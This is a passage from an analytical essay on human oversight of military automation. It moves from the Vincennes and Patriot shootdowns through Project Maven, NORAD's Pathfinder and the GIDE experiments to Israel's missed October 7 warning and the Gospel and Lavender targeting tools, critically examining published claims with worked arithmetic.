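The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing on information about tracks, began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new evidence to fit what they expect. In this explanation, the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, so he expected it to descend.

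This is plausible, though the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining the error in hindsight. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Expectation would still help explain why nobody corrected him. Three other crew members supported his account, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Some of their memories were certainly wrong. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude about half a minute after the missile hit, as the plane fell.

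Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. He relied on the air warfare adviser beside him. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, found that this adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the read-out on his own console. The adviser explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. According to Crowe, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The adviser could have checked the read-out in that time, though there was no time for an inquiry.

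The ship's organisation and displays made that check less likely. Rogers had moved an experienced officer into the adviser's seat and left a much less experienced one in the usual air defence post, which removed a second check. The adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio. The four large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude as it changed, and one of them showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centre of the route, so it looked off course even though it was well inside the route.

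Experience in the Gulf may also have misled crews about how likely an attack was. In the month before, American ships there had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so an aircraft that a ship challenged was usually military. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while a censored list of F-14 patrols from there has only entries for eight in the preceding week. The gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual, though nobody could have said by how much.

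The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer repeated radio warnings as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Fogarty recommended that ships include the aircraft's transponder code in future warnings.

The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was sending out no radar signals. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Rogers had also noticed the lack of radar signals, and held his fire at 20 miles because of it.

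Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe argued that an unknown aircraft that kept approaching would have been treated as hostile anyway, and that it could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, and he considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing might well have made Rogers wait again, because he had already waited once when he lacked evidence. Crowe is right, though, that no single reading could have proved the aircraft civilian.

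The error also passed up the chain of command, because headquarters had no usable data link to the ship and relied on its crew's reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's first public claims, including that the aircraft was diving and had left its air corridor. Fogarty found that both of these claims were wrong.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and recommended no discipline. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. But the design also contributed, because it put the most useful number on small read-outs and let a supervisor query the wrong place. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary had announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays. The passengers might have lived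 if the officers had trusted the computer more. Fifteen years later, American missile crews in Iraq trusted their computers too much.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. Its semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, reports that one of its engineers told him the automatic mode had come from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would be a warhead, whereas Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

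When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because they could not have handled the details of intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles fast enough themselves. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. His 1992 paper warned about relying on automatic mode, but officers paid it little attention. The Army later used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

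During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. An aircraft returning to base can somewhat resemble such a missile when it descends towards a radar. Patriot had no general air defence role in the campaign, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

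A working identification system should have corrected the mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode IV, the military's coded system for recognising friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly. Exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had weak links with other radars and sometimes with their own headquarters, so crews had little independent evidence to check the software against.

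Crews also had little time. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second, for example, would cover 50 kilometres in 50 seconds. In that time a crew would have to notice the track, doubt its label, find other evidence and decide. If the label was right, they could be killed while they waited.

It is unclear how much a person contributed to the decision to fire at the Tornado. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the operators as in the loop, whereas the Defense Science Board calls the operating procedure "largely automatic". The distinction may have made little difference in practice, because crews had learned to trust the software.

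After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own radar seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight, and with no missile there, it locked onto an F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

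The launch required a human action, but the person who took it did not realise he was approving a launch. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably never knew they were firing near a friendly aircraft.

In a third incident, a Patriot system tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took it for an enemy missile site and attacked its radar.

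The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a million observations would have produced ten false targets, more than the nine real ones. Software that suits a heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

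The board recommended more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it. Hawley agreed about training but was less confident that operators could do the job at all. In 2004 a general had asked how to keep crews vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley thought people were very poor at this kind of supervision, for much the same reasons Bainbridge had given in 1983. Crews had practised "rote drills", and passing them counted as proof of readiness, but crews could carry out a procedure correctly without understanding when the software might be wrong. In Hawley's view, an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

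Hawley's account of events supports his own warning, and his 1992 paper was unpublished. A general warning about automation could not have predicted how often Patriot would fail. But the Army inquiry also criticised the drills, and the Defense Science Board separately found that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley reports that later training was not much longer than before, but taught crews to question how Patriot classified a track. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

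### Safeguards that help in one case and harm in another

The Vincennes and Patriot cases lead to nearly opposite advice about trusting the computer. Whether several other safeguards work also depends on which part of the system has failed.

| Safeguard | Where it would probably have helped | Where it could do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the computer over what people report | Vincennes, where Aegis showed the airliner climbing | Patriot, where the software had given the target the wrong label |
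| Require a person to approve each shot | The F/A-18, if the officer had known that his order meant approval | Interception during boost, or a large missile raid |
| Treat a civilian code as a sign of safety | Vincennes | A raid by military aircraft using civilian codes, as Iranian aircraft sometimes did |
| Wait for a second, independent source | The F/A-18, since no other sensor should have seen the false missile | A real missile attack in which the second report comes too late |

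Better displays would have fewer drawbacks. On the Vincennes, an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would not have delayed the captain. A Patriot crew might have benefited from seeing why the software had chosen a label and how doubtful the match was, if they had enough training to use the information. Neither change would have helped much with SDI's boost phase, when a person would have had no time to read a display or make a decision.

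Hawley accepts automatic operation against a large number of ballistic missiles. He argues that operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed and let some through. The Army had come to depend on automatic mode for that task because people could not work fast enough without it. But Patriot offered little between full automation and close human control, which was a problem in 2003, when the skies over Iraq contained a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

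After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only when it specifically authorised them. That protected friendly pilots, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile would often arrive before the battery received permission to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was never tested.

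## 2017 to 2024: pooling military data for earlier warning and faster targeting

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had too little independent evidence about the aircraft on their screens, American intelligence staff in the longer wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had more evidence than they could review. Drones filmed around the clock, and there were too few trained analysts to watch all the video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a commercial example of the scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

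Analysts also had to find and combine the data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that they had spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. His figures were from memory, not measured, but they help explain why the Pentagon came to treat access to data as essential for speed. On those figures, software that gathered the data instantly would have let analysts do the same work about 33 times as fast, while software that analysed it instantly would have saved only 3% of their time.

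### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, a team under Cukor, to bring machine learning into military operations. Its early work was on computer vision software, which finds and labels vehicles, people and other objects in video or photographs. The software learned from images that people had labelled by hand. They had labelled 150,000 by December 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

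The software did not transfer well from one place to another. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble. It is unclear what counted as a success, but a drop that large means that accuracy in one theatre is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Because of this poor transfer, Maven kept needing new data, and training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

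Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after its employees protested its involvement in military AI. Palantir joined soon afterwards and became the main company behind the Maven Smart System, which puts many data sources on one map and lets users act on them there. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

Accounts differ on whether Maven began as a targeting project. Pentagon officials presented it as an intelligence tool, but according to the review, Manson's book shows that they intended from the start to speed up finding and striking targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University based largely on interviews, found that the Army first gave the work to an intelligence brigade. The later move to artillery caused friction with intelligence staff, who had other plans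 for the money. Both accounts are probably right, because Cukor had long wanted to connect intelligence with operations, while the organisations around him expected something narrower. The change made mistakes more serious, because a wrong label on a targeting screen may lead to a strike rather than to another report in which an analyst can correct it.

### The orders to share data

While Maven was growing, the Pentagon outlined a much broader plan in 2019, called joint all-domain command and control, for the services to share data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025) describes the practice the Pentagon wanted to replace, in which analysts in an operations centre swivelled between screens showing data from several systems and typed the results into another system.

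The original slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter". Connecting each system directly to every other soon becomes unmanageable, because ten systems need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. If they all use a shared format, each needs only one connection.

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the services five "data decrees" in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). The decrees required offices to share data as widely as possible, list it in a common catalogue, provide connections that other machines could read, store it without tying it to particular hardware or software, and protect it. Hicks declared all the department's data "an enterprise resource" and gave the chief data officer access to all of it.

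She also wanted senior leaders to have a "single source of truth", on a platform called Advana. This is useful when two offices disagree about whose data is right. She did not apply the phrase to attack warning. Relying on a single source there would be dangerous, because if the source is wrong, every screen that draws on it will show the same error, as happened on 9 November 1979.

The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, found that the decrees to share data had been "difficult to operationalize and scale" and that access was still the central obstacle. The memo had not changed the rules on secrecy, and GAO found that overly restrictive classification remained a significant barrier. The officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution. Software can show each user only the data their clearance allows, as Maven does, but someone still has to decide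 how secret each item is.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended the plan to allies and added "combined" to its name. For 2025, it asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for related work. A senior Air Force official told GAO that by then most people considered it unrealistic to connect every sensor to every shooter.

### Pathfinder and the unused radar data

General Glen VanHerck, who commanded both NORAD and Northern Command, the American command for defending the homeland, argued for earlier warning and faster reporting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a warning went to one of NORAD's three regions before anyone called his headquarters. This took minutes, which VanHerck said was "not good enough."

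Pathfinder, a project of NORTHCOM commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck, applied machine learning to the North Warning System, a line of radars in the Arctic. In a Pentagon briefing on 28 July 2021, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), he said about 98% of the radars' data had previously gone unanalysed. Pathfinder assessed all of the raw signals instead of the processed reports that reached the air defence sectors.

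Most of what a radar receives is noise or echoes from weather, birds and the ground, so NORAD had not been missing 98% of aircraft. Ordinary processing removes this clutter so that operators see only returns strong enough to be aircraft, but it also removes some faint, real targets. Examining all the data should recover some of them, but there is fifty times as much of it, and software that made mistakes at the same rate as before would produce fifty times as many false alarms.

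One way around this is to compare several radar sweeps. Suppose noise produces a false echo at a given point in one sweep out of 100. If the noise in each sweep was independent, the chance of false echoes at five successive points along a plausible flight path would be one in 10 billion. Noise inside the receiver may well be independent, but echoes from a flock of birds are not, because the birds are still there on the next sweep. VanHerck did not explain how Pathfinder distinguished such echoes from aircraft. He also gave no false-alarm rate, count of aircraft the old method had missed, or independent test results, and none appear to have become public since.

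### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

VanHerck held the briefing to present the third of his Global Information Dominance Experiments. According to The Watch (2021), the first two took place in December 2020 and March 2021. ExecutiveGov (2021) describes the second as a virtual exercise involving every combatant command. The third ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and also involved allies. Its scenario was a confrontation with an unnamed major power that might threaten a supply route such as the Panama Canal.

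He explained the method using a car park as an example. Software counted the cars at a place of interest over a long period and learned the usual number. When the count moved outside limits that staff had set, the software raised an alert, and staff could direct a satellite to take a closer look. It could do the same with aircraft on a ramp or signs that a submarine was preparing to leave. He said his staff had been doing this for more than a year, so the monitoring went beyond the exercise.

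VanHerck said the result was "days of advanced warning". Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported that the commander's decision cycle had fallen from days to minutes "in some instances". Both claims describe much the same time saving. VanHerck said the main difference was how soon someone looked at an image. If a satellite photographed a naval base on Monday and an analyst would not have seen the picture until Thursday, software that flagged it within minutes would gain three days. It would gain nothing if the first visible sign appeared on Thursday, or if nobody had known what to look for. The "days" are therefore best understood as time that images no longer spent waiting to be seen. VanHerck named no real event in which the software had given warning that analysts would have missed.

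Learning the usual count first was a clear improvement on the KGB's RYAN programme, whose officers reported suspicious signs without knowing how common those signs were in peacetime. It does not eliminate false alarms. If the software watched 1,000 sites and each crossed its limit on 1% of ordinary days, staff would receive an average of ten false alerts a day. A satellite could confirm that a car park was full, but not whether the drivers were there to prepare for war.

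A reporter asked whether the system could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if worried people saw what they expected in the data. VanHerck answered that "humans still make all the decisions" and that earlier warning would make escalation less likely, because leaders would have time to call the other side or move forces as a deterrent. That is a good argument when the warning is correct, but moving forces in response to a false warning could alarm the opponent and cause the preparations the software was designed to detect.

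VanHerck's answer about human decisions was also narrower than it sounded, because people still chose the response but software now chose which images they should examine. A commander could question an alert much more easily than the lack of one, which would have required someone to look through the images the software had passed over. VanHerck wanted intelligence agencies to release raw data sooner, so that machines could examine it before an analyst had spent days on it. This would postpone or eliminate the analyst's first look and any doubts it might raise.

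VanHerck thought the software was ready for use "tomorrow" and that commands could develop their procedures while using it, instead of waiting years for formal testing. He acknowledged that the public, Congress and the Pentagon would need to trust the software, but he offered little evidence for them to judge it by.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the series and relaunched it in January 2023 with the fifth experiment. According to MeriTalk, the office planned a new round every 90 days. In early 2024 Hicks announced that it had delivered a "minimum viable capability" for joint command and control, which she called "real and ready", as reported in Nextgov's *DOD's emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024). A year later GAO found that lessons from the experiments reached too few people and that the Pentagon still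 had no framework for measuring progress towards joint command and control. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging Hicks's claim.

### Scarlet Dragon

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which has to deploy at short notice, ran the exercises that did most to turn Maven into a targeting system. The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, began in late 2020 under General Michael Kurilla. Crews practised the whole process of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They started with basic simulations and progressed to firing live ammunition at practice targets.

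In Maven, algorithms marked objects in the images, analysts reviewed the marks, and the software carried a strike request through the chain of command to a firing unit. Staff could then record the damage in the same system. A human was formally in the loop because commanders had to approve each strike.

In the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images and a Marine missile system hit it. Passing the target digitally from one to the other took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took less than one, as the Corps's deputy commander said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The improvement is probably real, but a first trial with unfamiliar equipment makes a generous baseline. In the Iraq war of 2003, the air force's targeting cell had sometimes arranged support for special forces within two or three minutes. The figure also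 measures how fast a target moved between units, which has no bearing on whether it was the right target. (An inflatable tank is cheap to shoot at. In war it would usually be a decoy, and an algorithm that reported it as a tank would have been fooled.)

There is some evidence that soldiers questioned what the software showed them. Probasco reports that they noticed when weather changes made an algorithm less accurate, worked with the developers to improve it, and at times switched algorithms off. One soldier initially thought the software did not work at all. These users could see the images that the software had labeled and had time to examine them.

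They might not keep that time, because Army leaders hoped the system would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting decisions to reject a target. If twenty people divided the work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks. If every decision needed two people, they would have 36 seconds. As of 2024, no exercise was known to have achieved this rate.

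### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven also comes from Probasco's study. She wrote that the Corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Army Times reported this as 20 soldiers managing "the same workload". In 2026 CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

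Probasco cited no source for the claim in the study and did not explain what "performance" meant. She had interviewed many of the people involved and attended a development exercise in June 2023. But the Corps was a partner in the research and supplied data from the system, so the study was not an independent test.

Records from 2003 suggest that the comparison confused the entire air operations centre with the much smaller cell that dealt with urgent targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the whole centre on 21 March 2003. This is probably the source of the 2,000, although nobody has confirmed it. Those people planned or managed more than 41,000 flights, including refuelling, transport and reconnaissance. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article Orban wrote during the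 war, describes the cell for urgent targets as a "25-person team".

| | Iraq, 2003 | Scarlet Dragon, by 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting cell | 25 people | About 20 people |
| Wider organisation | 1,966 people in the air operations centre | No published total, but at least 21 companies helped build the software |
| Work done | 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other mobile or important targets in 30 days | No published total |
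| Accuracy | Not part of the summary | No published comparison |

The Corps's cell had about five fewer people than the 2003 cell. The 2003 cell relied on the planners around it, so 25 is too low as a count of everyone who contributed. But the Corps's cell also relied on others, including satellite operators, image labellers, and company engineers who sat beside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would include supporting staff for both cells or for neither.

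The workload the Corps matched is just as uncertain. The 842 missions of 2003 come to about 28 a day, or one every 51 minutes. Matching that average would show much less than matching the cell's fastest responses or its busiest hour. The 2003 summary also counts the missions carried out, but not how many hit the intended target or harmed civilians. The cell had to pick out targets among real people and vehicles in a country at war, while the Corps fired at practice targets on its own ranges.

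Accuracy figures for Maven may exist, because the project hired a company called MORSE to test its software continuously. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the project in 2022 and approved of how it managed its contracts, but that does not show whether Maven found the right targets. Maven very likely saved a great deal of typing and telephoning, and a small team could plausibly do work that had once needed several. The evidence does not support a hundredfold saving or show that the faster cell was as accurate.

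### How exercises led to wider access and new routines

Hicks's memo had told officials to expand data tools that had "proven themselves" in operations, simulations and experiments. A successful exercise could therefore justify giving a tool more data, and the next exercise could test it with that data. Other services and commands connected their own systems to Maven in an October 2021 exercise, the Space Force joined in February 2023, and NATO members took part that year. When Kurilla moved to Central Command he took the approach with him, and by August 2024 staff there were using Maven in real operations. The exercises were a sensible way to test whether systems could exchange data, but the published successes were mostly about speed and connection, so they were weaker evidence that staff could rely on what the software found.

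Developers updated the software every 90 days, in time with the Corps's exercises, and officers revised their procedures alongside it. Requests, approvals and damage reports came to follow the steps in the software. Scarlet Dragon's soldiers practised on the system they would use in war, whereas the System Training Program of the 1950s had trained air defence crews on equipment that SAGE was about to replace. Using the real system made Scarlet Dragon's training more realistic, but it also made it easier for the software's sequence of steps to become the only one the soldiers knew well.

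It is hard to say whether the Corps depended on Maven by 2024. Probasco wrote that without it Army artillery staff had no easy access to satellite data, so to that extent it gave them something new instead of replacing an older tool. Staff could still work by hand, but a command that has come to expect a target in one minute can no longer meet that standard by telephone. The most direct test would have been a round in which the cell lost the software and had to carry on, but neither Probasco nor Army Times describes one. The Pentagon has since ordered that Maven become a permanent programme, and in March 2026 the Army announced plans to teach it in its schools (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

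## 2021 to 2024: Israel's missed warning and its machine-proposed targets

In 2021, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) already had much of what VanHerck wanted. After communication failures in the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli intelligence agencies had put their data into one shared database, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. They could search it for signs of an attack from the Gaza Strip, which is only about 40 kilometres long. In December 2021, the IDF's *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?* described analysts using such systems to identify a planned rocket attack.

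On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, launched a surprise attack on Israel. About 5,500 attackers crossed the border, most through 114 breaches in the fence, according to IDF findings reported by JNS. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostage.

Three years later, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). The official record therefore comes mainly from agencies that investigated themselves. In November 2025, an army panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of these inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to Lappin. The panel found that the investigators often lacked expertise, Ynet reported.

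### The signs that Israel already had

In 2022 the Israeli army obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for a mass invasion and code-named it Jericho Wall. The plan called for an attack on a holiday or sabbath, with drones knocking out cameras and communications before fighters reached villages and bases. Hamas followed the plan almost exactly, according to Hanauer and Connell's 2024 study for an American defence research institute, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

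They also describe most of the other signs below. The sign involving SIM cards comes from an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, which Michigan Public (2025) reported. The plan's earlier history comes from a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, which Al-Araby Al-Jadeed and Felesteen relayed in Arabic.

| Sign | Who raised it | How officials discounted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
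| Versions of the invasion plan, from 2016 or 2017 | Intelligence staff | They thought Hamas incapable of it, and senior officers did not know that the 2022 version had predecessors |
| A July 2022 briefing on the plan, calling it the gravest threat on that front | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer | They took no action |
| Hamas training that matched the plan | Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit | A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary" |
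| Changed activity along the fence | Border sentries | They saw Hamas's military activity as aspirational or for show |
| A report of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur | A Shin Bet informant in Gaza | They ignored it, although they considered the source credible |
| 45 SIM cards switched on from 5 October | Shin Bet | They noted that a similar number had come on a year earlier |

Some of Israel's failures were in collecting intelligence. It had few human sources in Gaza, had closed the army unit that read public sources, and had reassigned intelligence staff to work on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. DW reports that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out. That seems to contradict Kan, unless earlier versions had reached some units but not the people assessing Hamas's intentions. Even so, Turgeman's panel found that the army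 already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*.

The larger failure was in interpretation. Israeli leaders believed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and would avoid a major war. Ten days before the attack, the prime minister, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation.

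The response to the SIM cards was defensible in itself. Unlike the KGB with RYAN, Shin Bet checked how common the sign was in quieter times, though it looked at only one earlier year. But investigators counted five warning signs that night, and officers explained them away, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

Suppose each sign was four times as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. An officer who initially put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 would raise it only to 1 in 2,500 after seeing one sign. All five would raise it to about 9% if they were independent, and even that would have justified waking the bases along the border. An officer who took Jericho Wall seriously and started at 1 in 100 would have reached 91%. The signs would count for less if a Hamas exercise could have caused several of them at once.

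The response was also inadequate. Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies at 4:30 a.m., two hours before the attack, and a small team went south. The offices of the prime minister and defence minister received reports, but nobody woke either man. DW reports that planners had expected Hamas to cross at no more than eight points, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. An earlier alarm would probably have saved lives, but the troops on the border would still have prepared for a much smaller attack.

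### Border sensors and the emphasis on AI

Hanauer and Connell criticise Israel's over-confidence in technical intelligence and in the technology protecting the border. That confidence made it easier to send people elsewhere. Attacks in the West Bank required soldiers and police on the ground, whereas the Iron Dome anti-missile system could deal with rockets from Gaza. But under the Jericho Wall plan, Hamas would first disable the cameras and communications, so anyone who believed the plan should have wanted a defence that could work without them.

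Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's intense focus on AI was also a significant reason for the surprise. By then 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. The unit had cut Arabic specialists, and junior analysts found it harder to take a warning directly to top commanders. Roni Numa, a retired general, is now investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, he said he was amazed that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture.

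These changes may well have made a warning less likely to get through, but there is no good evidence that an algorithm caused the failure. People read and rejected both the plan and the sergeant's email. Turgeman's panel named six causes, listed by Israel National News. AI is not among them, although "flawed organizational and operational culture" could include the emphasis on technology. Israel made a similar mistake before the 1973 war, without machine learning. Unit 8200 had removed several leaders who resisted the changes, so its former officers may not be neutral judges of them.

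### What Gospel and Lavender took in and put out

During the war that followed, two of the army's tools became well known. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes places to strike. According to the Post, it combines predictions from hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, social networks and data from underground seismic sensors. It produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. Intelligence sources said in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) that Gospel also recommended striking the homes of suspected militants.

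Lavender reportedly scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, on a scale of 1 to 100 according to Fortune (2024). Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could often changing phones or addresses. Officers set the score above which a person could become a target, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones to alert operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home.

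Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, or shares its technology with a tool that does. With this method, engineers give a program examples of known militants, and it searches everyone else's data for similar patterns. The unlabelled people include both civilians and undiscovered militants, so the engineers have no confirmed group of civilians on which to measure false alarms. The program might also flag a militant's relatives, who may share his chat groups and change address when he does.

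The IDF disputes this description. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He may have been describing a different tool, but the IDF's denial covered any such system.

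### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until early 2023 and a strong supporter of AI. He told Ynet, as +972 Magazine quotes him, that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in one day. He was talking about the 11-day war of May 2021. Later reports, such as one by Arab News in September 2026, repeat the figures without that context.

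At that rate the machine would have produced 1,100 targets in 11 days. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that data science had helped the army hit 450. The army's totals for whole campaigns, as reported by +972 Magazine, also help in assessing Kochavi's claim.

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 to 2009 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
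| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The army was striking more than 100 targets a day long before it had Gospel, so 50 a year cannot have been its normal rate of finding them. It struggled to sustain that pace because it ran out of targets. Intelligence sources said that no targets of military value were left after three weeks in 2014, or after ten days in 2021. If so, many of the 100 targets a day that the machine generated in 2021 may have had little military value.

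In 2023 Gospel refilled the target list when it ran low, two people familiar with the operation told the Post. But the army had also widened what it would strike. In the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force said every strike had a legitimate military target.

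### The dispute over brief approvals

In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. One said people were often only a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did so despite knowing the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to a passage in Longreads (2024). Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' claims.

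The Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, notes that Lavender reportedly marked at least 37,000 people in the first six weeks. If the error rate was 10%, meaning that 10% of those people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. But an "error rate" can also mean the share of civilians whom the tool marks. For example, if it screened a million people, including 30,000 militants, and marked 90% of the militants and only 1% of the civilians, about a quarter of the people on its list would be civilians. The army's public account of Lavender includes neither error rate.

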